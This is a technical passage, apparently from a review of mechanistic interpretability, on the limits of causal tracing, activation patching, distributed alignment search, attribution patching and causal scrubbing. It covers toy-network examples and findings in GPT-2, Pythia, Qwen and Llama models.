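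Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the same comparison one fact at a time, using 652 facts known to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit at a layer should work better for the facts that tracing places there. At layer 6, where ROME edits this model by default, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits outside those layers could still change them.

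Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the finding also held for other editing methods, and for scores that checked paraphrases and related facts. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, with the same noisy prompts and the same target answer. The choice of layer still mattered far more, and the tracing result explained only about a further 3% of the variation.

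They suggest this happens because each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Causal tracing may still correctly locate where the model carries a fact during a run, but a successful edit is only weak evidence for this, because edits also succeed in places where tracing finds nothing. The tracing map also depends on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda found that its peak in the same model mostly disappeared when they replaced words instead of adding noise.

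### Interaction with the rest of the run

A patched run mixes two inputs, with one component's activation from the source and everything else from the base. The measured effect can therefore depend on how the two combine. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, separate out this dependence. Write $Y(r, c)$ for the output when the rest of the model runs on input $r$ and the component has its activation from input $c$, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Then

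$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$$
$$\text{noising effect} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$$
$$\text{interaction} = \text{noising effect} - \text{denoising effect}$$

Suppose the output is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't. In the AND circuit, noising A has an effect of 1 and denoising it has an effect of 0, so the interaction is +1. In the OR circuit, the interaction is −1. In the small four-number network, it is always 0 because the output is a weighted sum. For example, copying the first coordinate changes $y$ by 2 in either direction.

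Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can be no larger than the product of three quantities: how far the component's output moves between the two inputs, how far the rest of the residual stream moves, and how sharply the later layers curve. The interaction can therefore be larger when the prompts differ more. Their measurements in GPT-2 Small fit this. On a grammar task where the two prompts differ in a single word, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the names were swapped and 0.509 when three unrelated names replaced the originals. With unrelated names in the larger GPT-2 Medium, it was 0.15.

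A head can have a large effect under denoising and a small one under noising, or the reverse. One name mover, L9H9 (layer 9, head 9), had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, at 2.575, but a noising effect of only 0.294. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 (the size of the known circuit) under noising, but only one did under denoising. The corrupted prompt has three unrelated names, so no name repeats, and restoring one of these heads has little effect while the rest of the run is corrupted.

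Using very similar prompts reduces the interaction but can also hide part of the mechanism. With swapped names, four of those nine heads would fall outside the top 26 under noising, including one that ranked second with unrelated names.

The effect of patching many heads at once also isn't the sum of their single-head scores. Patching the 26 circuit heads with corrupted activations lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted. A benchmark built on artificial transformers could easily miss such effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 transformers compiled from known programs.

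### Errors in the fast approximation

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which is expensive in a large model. Researchers often use attribution patching instead, which estimates all the effects from one backward pass (the calculation that gives the output's sensitivity to every activation):

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

Here $M$ is the output measure, $\nabla_a M$ is its gradient with respect to the activation $a$, and $\delta$ is the source activation minus the base activation. The approximation treats the rest of the network as linear. If $M = a^2$ and the patch changes $a$ from 1 to 3, the true effect is $9-1=8$, but the estimate is the slope at $a=1$ times the change in $a$, which is $2 \times 2 = 4$.

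*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimates with exact patches for fourteen model-task pairs. On the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the approximation underestimated the effect of head L4H11 by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th. A researcher who used the approximation to pick the top 20 heads for closer study would have missed this head.

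The main cause is curvature in the layers after the patched component, so earlier fixes that corrected only for the component's own curvature could not remove the error. Zhang and Wang add the next term of the expansion, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ describes how the gradient changes. In the $a^2$ example, this adds the missing 4. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, it reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the correction into five smaller steps reduced it to 3%. But in Pythia-410M, the single-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while the five-step correction reduced it only from 22% to 18%. For factual recall in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, five steps reduced the error only from 53% to 49%.

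## Patches that give the right answer by a route the model does not use

Copying only the part of an activation that the explanation is about limits what a patch can transfer. But it also allows a new kind of mistake, in which the patch produces exactly the predicted answer through a computation the network never performs on ordinary inputs.

### Subspace patching and distributed alignment search

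Researchers often expect a network to store a feature along a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, subspace patching gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\, v$$

The bracket is the difference between the two runs along $v$. Everything perpendicular to $v$ keeps its base value. With $v = (1,0,0,0)$, for example, the patch copies only the first coordinate.

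The hard part is finding $v$. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced a way to learn it, distributed alignment search (DAS), in 2023. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, set the method out in general form. The researcher starts with a simple algorithm that might explain the network. For the Mary-and-John task (IOI), it could be "check whether the repeated name came first or second, then output the other name". This algorithm has one intermediate variable, the position of the repeated name. For each pair of inputs, the researcher works out what the algorithm would output on the base input if that variable had its source value. DAS then searches for a change of coordinates $W$ such that swapping a few of the new coordinates makes the real network give that output:

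$$\hat{h} = W^{-1}\left((I - D)\, W h_{\text{base}} + D\, W h_{\text{source}}\right)$$

$D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate that comes from the source and a 0 for the others. Training adjusts $W$ to make the algorithm's output more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new input pairs on which the patched network gives the algorithm's output.

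The training rewards any $W$ that changes the output as predicted. Nothing in it checks whether the network uses those coordinates when nobody intervenes.

### A false success in the small network

In the four-number network, $h = (s, sm, s, 0)$ and $y = h_1 + h_2 + 4h_4$. The direction $v = (0,0,1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ combines $h_3$, the unused copy of the sign, with the dormant coordinate $h_4$, so a researcher who claimed that the network carries the sign along $v$ would be wrong.

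To test the claim by patching, take a source input with the opposite sign. Then $v \cdot h_{\text{source}} = -s/\sqrt{2}$ and $v \cdot h_{\text{base}} = s/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $-\sqrt{2}\,s\,v = (0,0,-s,-s)$. This gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = (s,\; sm,\; 0,\; -s) \qquad\qquad y = s + sm - 4s = s(m-3)$$

Since $m$ is 1 or 2, the answer always flips. When $m=1$, the patched output exactly matches the output for a natural input of the opposite sign and the same strength.

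The claim also passes an ablation test. Projecting $v$ out of the activation subtracts $(0,0,s/2,s/2)$, which lowers the mean of $s \cdot y$ from 2.5 to 0.5. A constructed activation that contains only the sign along $v$, $(0,0,s/2,s/2)$, gives $y=2s$, which always has the right sign. So $v$ looks necessary and sufficient.

| Test | Activation inserted | $y$ | $y$ with the fourth coordinate held at 0 |
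|---|---|---|---|
| Patch $v$ from the opposite sign | $(s, sm, 0, -s)$ | $s(m-3)$ | $s(m+1)$ |
| Project $v$ out | $(s, sm, s/2, -s/2)$ | $s(m-1)$ | $s(m+1)$ |
| Build the activation from $v$ alone | $(0, 0, s/2, s/2)$ | $2s$ | $0$ |

All three results come from the fourth coordinate, which stays at 0 on ordinary inputs but becomes nonzero under each intervention. When we hold it at 0, the patch and the ablation leave the output at its normal value of $s(m+1)$, and the constructed activation produces nothing. We can do this only because we know which coordinate is dormant.

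Makelov and colleagues give a general method for building such patches by adding two directions. Activations on the two inputs differ along the first, called disconnected, but it has no effect on later layers. A change along the second, called dormant, would change the output, but the value along it is about the same on both inputs. Patching along the sum adds half of the difference along the disconnected direction to the dormant one. Patching along either direction alone has almost no effect.

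### The same effect in GPT-2

The MLP layers of a transformer have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 numbers and multiplies them by a matrix to produce 768. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, or three quarters, therefore have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in IOI. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use this signal to attend to the right name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these heads and the name movers, but earlier researchers had found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. In the results below, a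 reduction of more than 100% means that on average the model scores the wrong name higher than the right one.

| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
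| The same without the part that the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output by itself eliminates most of the direction's effect. Patching the whole MLP doesn't reproduce the effect either, and slightly strengthens the right answer. Similarly, copying both the third and fourth coordinates in the small network leaves $y$ unchanged, because the fourth is 0 in the source run too. The residual stream direction does much better on these checks. It is also close to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

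The researchers tested the directions on names, objects, places and sentence templates that were not in the DAS training data, so overfitting does not easily explain the MLP result. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the effect depends very little on the MLP itself. They argue that such directions probably exist in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

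They found a similar effect for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along one direction could make the model give a different landmark's city, but not after they removed the disconnected part. This helps explain why fact editing can succeed in layers where causal tracing finds nothing. In layers 20 to 35, ROME edits have nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction, which depends almost entirely on a disconnected part. An edit can therefore create a new route to the answer whether or not the layer stored the original fact. They compared the edits and interventions on the new answer's probability and the overall disturbance to the layer's output, but not on whether related facts changed sensibly.

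### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a Stanford group that includes several of the people who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Geiger also co-authored the version of Makelov and colleagues' paper published at the ICLR conference. The two groups hardly disagree about the numbers. When the Stanford group repeated the IOI experiment, DAS reached about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

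Wu and colleagues interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything, since the model itself solves 91.6% of the prompts and DAS often scores around 85% in their own work. They also object to measuring the fractional fall in logit difference. If the right name's probability among the two names drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer doesn't change. The measure can mislead in this way, but the IOI result isn't such a case, because a 46.7% reduction takes the model's usual odds from 33 to 1 down to roughly 6 to 1. Other components also contribute to the same signal, so few components could flip the answer alone.

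Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Each direction came from one pair of facts, with no other facts to test it on. A direction learned this way may mean only "give the source's answer". Makelov and colleagues themselves write in the conference version that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for disconnected parts can reject a correct explanation. They use the three-number network that the small one here is based on, with $h = (x, 0, x)$ and $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. The third coordinate carries $x$ to the output. If the base input is 1 and the source is 5, patching this coordinate gives the correct output, 5. Removing its disconnected part leaves the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along that gives only 1.8.

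However, this vector has length 0.45, and the patching formula requires length 1. Rescaling it gives the full 5, although they write that this would make the problem worse. But the illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. The network has a single output, so only one direction affects it, and every direction put through the check becomes that one. The check therefore cannot distinguish the two in this example, though it has far more information for distinguishing directions in an MLP whose output has 768 dimensions.

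The deeper disagreement is about what counts as the network's mechanism. The small network's dormant term can be written as

$$4h_4 = 2(h_3 + h_4) - 2(h_3 - h_4)$$

On ordinary inputs, the two terms on the right are $2s$ and $-2s$. So we can describe the network either as having an unused coordinate or as sending the sign through two more channels that cancel exactly. Patching along $v$ changes one channel but not the other. Both descriptions are mathematically correct, and Wu and colleagues regard such cases as "a simple fact about the geometry of representations" that interpretability methods should discover.

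Makelov and colleagues accept that they have no definition of the true mechanism, and that a change of coordinates can make the illusory direction look like the real one. They still think exact cancellation is unlikely to be widespread, particularly since the effect also appears with random weights. Under either description, the contribution is zero until someone intervenes, so the patch shows that $v$ can control the output but not that the network relies on it in ordinary runs. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, and note that a feature can be useful for control even when the explanation of its role is wrong.

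The risk grows as the search is allowed more flexible maps. The version of DAS above allows only linear changes of coordinates. According to Liu and Chen, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a flexible enough map can align any network with any algorithm. Grant and colleagues note that this result rests on several assumptions, including that the map is nonlinear and sufficiently powerful. Where those assumptions hold, a perfect alignment score would not be evidence for any particular algorithm, because any other algorithm could get the same score.

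### Leaving the natural distribution

An intervention can only trigger a dormant route by putting the network into a state that ordinary inputs don't produce. Grant and colleagues show that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Take a source at $c + (r, 0)$ and a base at $c + (0, r)$, both on the edge of the disc. Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives

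$$\hat{h} = c + (r, r) \qquad\qquad \lVert \hat{h} - c \rVert = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} > r$$

The patched activation is outside the disc, although each of its coordinates has a natural value. They prove that the same problem arises for most other shapes. The exception is a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes, where any combination of natural values is natural.

They also measured the problem in language models for three methods: adding the difference between two averages, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a variant of DAS. Their measure was the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, the changed activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

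An unnatural activation can be harmless. If its unnatural part lies in a direction that later layers ignore, that part does not affect what they compute. A patch can also be harmless if it changes only the size of a value and later layers use only its sign.

Grant and colleagues construct a harmful case with two classes and three hidden units. A positive total from the units means class A, and the third unit is 0 on every natural input. They add the average difference between the classes to the two class B activations, and both become class A. One changes class through a unit that natural class A inputs also use, but the other does so entirely through the third unit, which rises from 0 to 0.5. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both as successes.

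The damage can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the same patched activation gives class A when a separate context value is below 0.75 and an unrelated class C when it is between 0.75 and 1. Without the patch, no context value in that range produces class C. A test using only a context value below 0.75 would miss this, and it is impossible to test every context.

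### Planting hidden routes in real models

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful patches used a dormant route. Liu and Chen avoid this problem by adding dormant routes themselves. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, using GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The main tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after openings like "The king from Paris said that".

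Each planted unit computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot \tilde{x} - b)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the input to a later MLP layer and $u$ is a chosen direction. The threshold $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot \tilde{x}$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers don't change, but an intervention can push it over the threshold.

The planted units influence the answer in one of four ways: directly, through one existing neuron, through 64 existing neurons, or through 128 neurons that each stay within their natural range. In the last design, called in-range, only the combination of values is unnatural. To test whether a successful patch depended on a planted route, the researchers switched the route off and checked whether the answer reverted.

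The researchers tested whether wrong-route successes can be detected by how far the patched activation is from real ones. They scored several distance measures, with 0.5 again meaning chance. Two of them scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, worse than guessing, and neither scored above 0.62 on either task. Wrong-route successes were often closer to the natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking push can be enough to trigger a planted route, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a bigger one.

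Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction, was inconsistent, with scores from 0.28 to 0.82. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) introduces a library for studying reward models (the models that score answers during training) that flags a patch as harmful if its Mahalanobis distance and its effect are both large. Most successful patches have large effects, so whether one is flagged depends mainly on its distance. Liu and Chen did not test this library or any reward models, but their results give little reason to trust its labels without further checks.

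### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen get better results by looking at what happens after the patch. For each later MLP neuron, they record its range in natural runs that give the same answer as the patched run. They then repeat the patched run while forcing every neuron to stay within its range, and measure how much of the decision disappears:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD} - \text{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\right)}{\text{median natural } |\text{LD}|}$$

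HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution, and LD is the logit difference. A score of 1 means that unnatural activity supplied as much support for the answer as the model has on a typical prompt. Holding the small network's fourth coordinate at 0 is a similar operation. For $s=1$ and $m=1$, the patch along $v$ gives $y=-2$, and holding the coordinate at 0 returns $y$ to 2. Dividing this loss of 4 by the median natural size of $y$, which is 2.5, gives a score of 1.6.

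When individual neurons left their natural range, this test picked out the wrong-route successes with scores of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model, partly because it is designed to detect range violations. In-range routes are more informative, and there the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Liu and Chen then tried moving each layer's activity towards similar natural activity before clamping it. This raised the score to 0.73–0.85 in both Pythia models and on the is/are task in Qwen, but on pronouns it was only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2. No method they tested detects in-range routes reliably.

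The experiments also confirm that DAS is good at finding hidden routes. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task in models with detectable planted routes, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on those routes. For the is/are task, the share was 47–76% in Qwen but only 0.2–7% in GPT-2, probably because GPT-2's own signal is strong for that task.

They also ran a restricted version of DAS that could not use the main directions of variation or the direction that normally works. On pronouns, it still succeeded on 8–26% of examples, mostly through planted routes. So a high DAS score is weak evidence about the mechanism the model normally uses whenever an easier route may exist.

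### How often it happens without planted routes

The rates in unmodified models are much lower. For average differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes had an HPC above 1 in any model and task. In Pythia-6.9B, when the researchers excluded only one main direction of variation, even restricted DAS had no successes with an HPC above 1, out of 2,232 across three tasks. Restricted DAS probably worked there because the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded direction.

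Qwen2.5-7B is the exception. With one direction excluded, 49 of 154 restricted-DAS successes on the is/are task had an HPC above 1, as did 10 of 71 on pronouns. All were at the final token and involved neurons that are normally active but went outside their usual range, so these routes, unlike the small network's fourth coordinate, were not silent. These cases are only candidates, because clamping can itself trigger self-repair, which may exaggerate a patch's dependence on unnatural activity.

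The low rates don't settle the argument between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. On models with planted routes, the same threshold flagged 80–94% of the wrong-route successes that involved out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of the in-range ones. In addition, Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, whereas the original illusion was inside an MLP. Their results fit the view that ordinary patches to the residual stream are fairly safe, but don't show how often DAS goes wrong in an MLP's hidden activations.

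### Keeping interventions natural

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where no signal at the patched token position can bypass the patch, as it can when the patch is inside an MLP. They also recommend checking which components write to a direction and which use it, rather than relying on the output alone.

Another approach is to change what DAS optimises. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for the distance between the patched activation and an average of natural activations that have the intended values of the algorithm's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to new classes.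 But the method penalises harmless and harmful differences alike, and Liu and Chen's results show that a small distance at the patched site doesn't rule out a hidden route.

Liu and Chen apply a penalty to the later layers instead. In GPT-2 with detectable planted routes, the penalty cut the share of DAS's pronoun successes that depended mainly on those routes from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when DAS could not use the genuine directions, 92–100% of the remaining successes still went through planted routes. The penalty therefore helps DAS find a legitimate solution only if one is available where it searches. They tried it only on GPT-2.

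*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) finds subspaces without optimising for the model's output. It divides the activation space so that each activation has a close neighbour within every subspace, and uses patching only to test the result. On five tests based on known GPT-2 Small circuits, the score for how strongly the effects concentrated in particular subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random division. Because the training never uses the model's answers, it does not select for dormant routes that change them, although a subspace could still contain one by accident.

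Finally, a researcher can correct an activation after changing it. Liu and Chen report that Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, train a diffusion model on a language model's activations and use it to move steered activations back towards natural ones. (Diffusion models are best known for generating images.) Like the distance measures, this works only on the activation at the site of the intervention, so a researcher would still need to check what the later layers do with it.

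## Causal scrubbing: swapping every activation the explanation calls equivalent

Causal scrubbing replaces almost every activation in a run, whereas a patch changes one part and leaves the rest in place, including anything the researcher has overlooked. For each point in the network, the researcher works out which inputs are equivalent under the explanation, then replaces the activation there with one from an equivalent input. If the network relies on something the explanation omits, the swaps will usually disrupt it and performance will drop.

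### Writing down a hypothesis

Redwood Research introduced the method in 2022. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, define a hypothesis as a combination of three things:

- A computational graph $G$ divides the network's computation into nodes joined by arrows. Researchers usually include the loss as the last node, so that the graph computes how well the network did on an input.
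- An interpretation graph $I$ has nodes that compute things a person can understand.
- A correspondence $c$ matches each node of $I$ to a different node of $G$. Wherever $I$ has an arrow between two nodes, $G$ must have one between their counterparts.

Any node of $G$ without a counterpart in $I$ is unimportant under the hypothesis.

The correspondence doesn't translate values between the two graphs. A researcher who thinks a node represents "the first number is above 3" needs to know which inputs have the same answer, but not which vector the network uses for "yes". Scrubbing can therefore test explanations that are too vague to build an activation from.

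Chan and colleagues use that feature in their example, where each input is three numbers and a true/false label. Under the hypothesis, node A represents whether the first number is above 3, node B represents whether the second is, and node D represents whether at least one of them is. The third number and node C don't matter under this hypothesis.

### The two kinds of swap

The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are both labeled "true". The first number is above 3 in both, so under the hypothesis A's activations on the two inputs are equivalent and can be swapped. The same goes for D, but not for B, because the second number is above 3 only in the first input.

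The other kind of swap replaces something that is unimportant according to the explanation. C's activation can come from any input. So can the second and third numbers that go into A, since A is supposed to depend only on the first.

To combine as many swaps as possible, the algorithm treats the network as a tree with a separate copy of the input for each path to the output. The third number that goes into A can then come from a different input than the third number that goes into B. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For the reference input (5, 6, 7), a run might go like this:

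1. The output node needs the label and D. The label stays "true". For D, the algorithm picks a random input with at least one of the first two numbers above 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. D needs A, B and C. For A, the algorithm picks an input that matches (8, 0, 4) in having a first number above 3, such as (9, 1, 2). For B, it picks one whose second number is not above 3, such as (2, 3, 6). For C, it picks any input, such as (1, 7, 5).
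3. A needs all three numbers. The first must be 9, but the others come from another random input, such as (4, 6, 1), so the network computes A on (9, 6, 1). It computes B in the same way, with 3 as the second number and random values for the others. It computes C on (1, 7, 5).
4. The network computes D from these three activations, and then the loss from D and the label.

Only the label now matches the original input. If the hypothesis is right, D should still represent "true", because 9 is above 3. The average loss over many such runs should be about the same as normal.

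Under the hypothesis, the network should get an input wrong whenever the label disagrees with the rule about numbers above 3. If the network gets these inputs right by using extra information, the swap at D mixes them with ordinary inputs and the loss rises.

Redwood Research chose resampling to stay close to the natural distribution, but the combinations can still be unnatural because A, B and C come from different inputs. In principle, these combinations could trigger a dormant route, as a patch can.

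### How much performance the hypothesis recovers

The usual score works like loss recovery, but with shuffled labels as the baseline instead of an ablation:

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

$L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after the researcher shuffles the labels, which breaks any connection between the network's answers and the right ones.

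Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction". Suppose a network gives the right answer a probability of 99% in a balanced yes/no task. Its loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.01. Shuffling the labels raises the loss to 2.31, because half of those confident answers are now wrong. A scrubbed network that always answered 50–50 would have a loss of 0.69 and so would score 70%, although its answers would contain no information about the input.

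### Results for parentheses and induction

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Earlier work on the model had produced three claims:

1. Three attention heads supply the information that matters for the answer. Two of them check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. The third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
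2. The first two heads use only their input at the first position, which carries the overall proportion of opening parentheses and the identity of the first one.
3. The third head uses its input at every position, which carries whether the nesting depth there is negative, counting from the right.

| Claims in the hypothesis | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
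| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

The score falls because each added claim allows more swaps. Under claim 1 alone, a head's output can come from any string with the same result on its check, but the head still computes that output from one complete, real string. Claim 2 also allows the researcher to replace everything the first two heads receive except two facts about the string. If the heads used only those two facts, the extra swaps would not lower the score. The drop from 93% to 88% suggests that they also use other information.

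Adding claim 2 lowers the score by 5 points and adding claim 3 lowers it by 9, but adding both lowers it by 21. The two checks may partly compensate for each other. Many unbalanced strings fail both, so a network with one unreliable check can still detect them with the other.

The second experiment tested explanations of induction heads, which help a language model continue repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is "A", these heads raise the score for "B". In a two-layer model, the simple explanation that the heads find an earlier copy of the current token and copy what followed it recovered 35%. Refining the explanation so that the heads also use several other sources of information to decide where to attend raised this to 86%.

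The heads do what the simple account describes, but that account leaves out much of what makes them useful on real text. An ablation would probably not have revealed this, because removing the heads damages induction under either account.

A high score means little unless the hypothesis is also specific. A hypothesis with a single node for the whole network allows no swaps that could change anything, so it always recovers 100%. At the other extreme, the hypothesis that the output does not depend on the input recovers 0%. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a broad hypothesis and watching the score while adding detail.

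### False hypotheses that pass

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small computations with known answers and found that it often worked well. They took a program that adds four digits in a fixed order and scrubbed it under 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. The right order gave an error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and the error grew as the hypothesis got more of the steps wrong.

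But some false hypotheses also passed. In one case, the task is to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The network returns the first bit, while the hypothesis is that it returns the second. Scrubbing can therefore swap any two inputs with the same second bit, which makes the first bit random.

| Input | Right answer | Network's output | Error | Mean error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
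| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 before and after scrubbing, so the hypothesis passes even though the error changed on every input. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation. This network does no better than it would with shuffled labels, so the recovery formula strictly gives 0/0, but they count it as 100%.

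Their other example avoids that problem. Each input is a list of digits followed by either +1 or −1, and the right answer is the sum of the whole list. The network computes the sum and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The hypothesis is that it ignores the last number. Scrubbing replaces that number at random:

- Half of the time, the replacement is the same and the error stays at 2.
- A quarter of the time, +1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4.
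- A quarter of the time, −1 replaces +1 and the error falls to 0.

The average is still 2, compared with 6 for shuffled labels, so the hypothesis recovers 100%. With squared error as the loss, the average would rise from 4 to 6 and expose the mistake.

Cancellation can happen only if the network makes errors, because swaps can't improve a perfect score. So the risk is greater for language models predicting ordinary text, where the loss is never close to zero, than for the parenthesis checker.

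A second kind of false pass involves two algorithms with the same input-output behaviour. For positive numbers, checking whether $a/b$ is above 1 gives the same answer as checking whether $a$ is greater than $b$. If one node of the interpretation covers the whole comparison, scrubbing can't show which method the network uses. Scheurer and colleagues confirmed this on pairs of numbers from 1 to 9, where the correct hypothesis and one with the wrong operation both had zero loss. The difference could matter later, because the methods disagree when $a$ is positive and $b$ is negative. A more detailed hypothesis would help. For example, scrubbing would normally reject an interpretation with separate nodes for the steps of one sorting algorithm if the network used another.

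### Average loss or individual outputs

Researchers could spot cancellation more easily by comparing the scrubbed and original outputs on each input before averaging. The two outputs differ half the time in the XOR case and by 1 on average in the sum case.

Redwood Research compared average losses instead because some of a network's behaviour is noise, and a researcher who wants to know why the loss is low may not care about reproducing it. If the measure covered every output, even a randomly initialised network would need a detailed explanation, although it does nothing interesting.

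A commenter on Scheurer and colleagues' work objected that a part with no net effect on one dataset can matter on another. For example, a leftover memorised rule might help as often as it hurts in testing, then cause wrong answers on new inputs. Individual outputs seem better for testing whether an explanation accounts for what the network does, while average loss suits the narrower question of why the network performs well on a particular dataset. Redwood's researchers told Scheurer and colleagues that they had also started to look at the loss on individual inputs.

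### One prediction, and a search for the worst one

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, replied to Scheurer and colleagues that causal scrubbing is best understood as a way to compute one strong prediction of a hypothesis, namely that making all the permitted swaps leaves the average result unchanged. Passing doesn't prove the hypothesis, since a false hypothesis can imply a true prediction, but a clear failure counts against it because a true hypothesis can't imply a false one. For that reason, he also rejected the complaint that causal scrubbing is too strict, though he was unsure how bad a middling score is. He regretted that Redwood had presented the method as a test of hypotheses.

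The same reasoning suggests a stricter version of the test. If a hypothesis is true, every set of swaps it permits should be harmless, not only the largest set. An adversary could look for the set that does the most damage. Shlegeris proposed letting the adversary add a second hypothesis and then allowing only swaps that preserve the values in both hypotheses.

In the XOR example, the adversary could add the condition that swaps must also preserve whether both bits are 1. Then 00 and 10 can still be swapped, but 01 and 11 must stay unchanged. The errors on 01 and 11 remain at 1, while the errors on 00 and 10 rise from 0 to an average of 0.5. The overall error is 0.75 instead of 0.5, so the false hypothesis fails. An adversary who could choose each swap individually could make every answer wrong by always replacing 00 with 10 and 10 with 00.

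Scheurer and colleagues agreed that looking at the worst case would catch their main examples, but they expected it to be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is, since one bad swap could ruin the score of a nearly correct explanation. Chan and colleagues had already concluded from the parenthesis experiments that something like adversarial checking is important.

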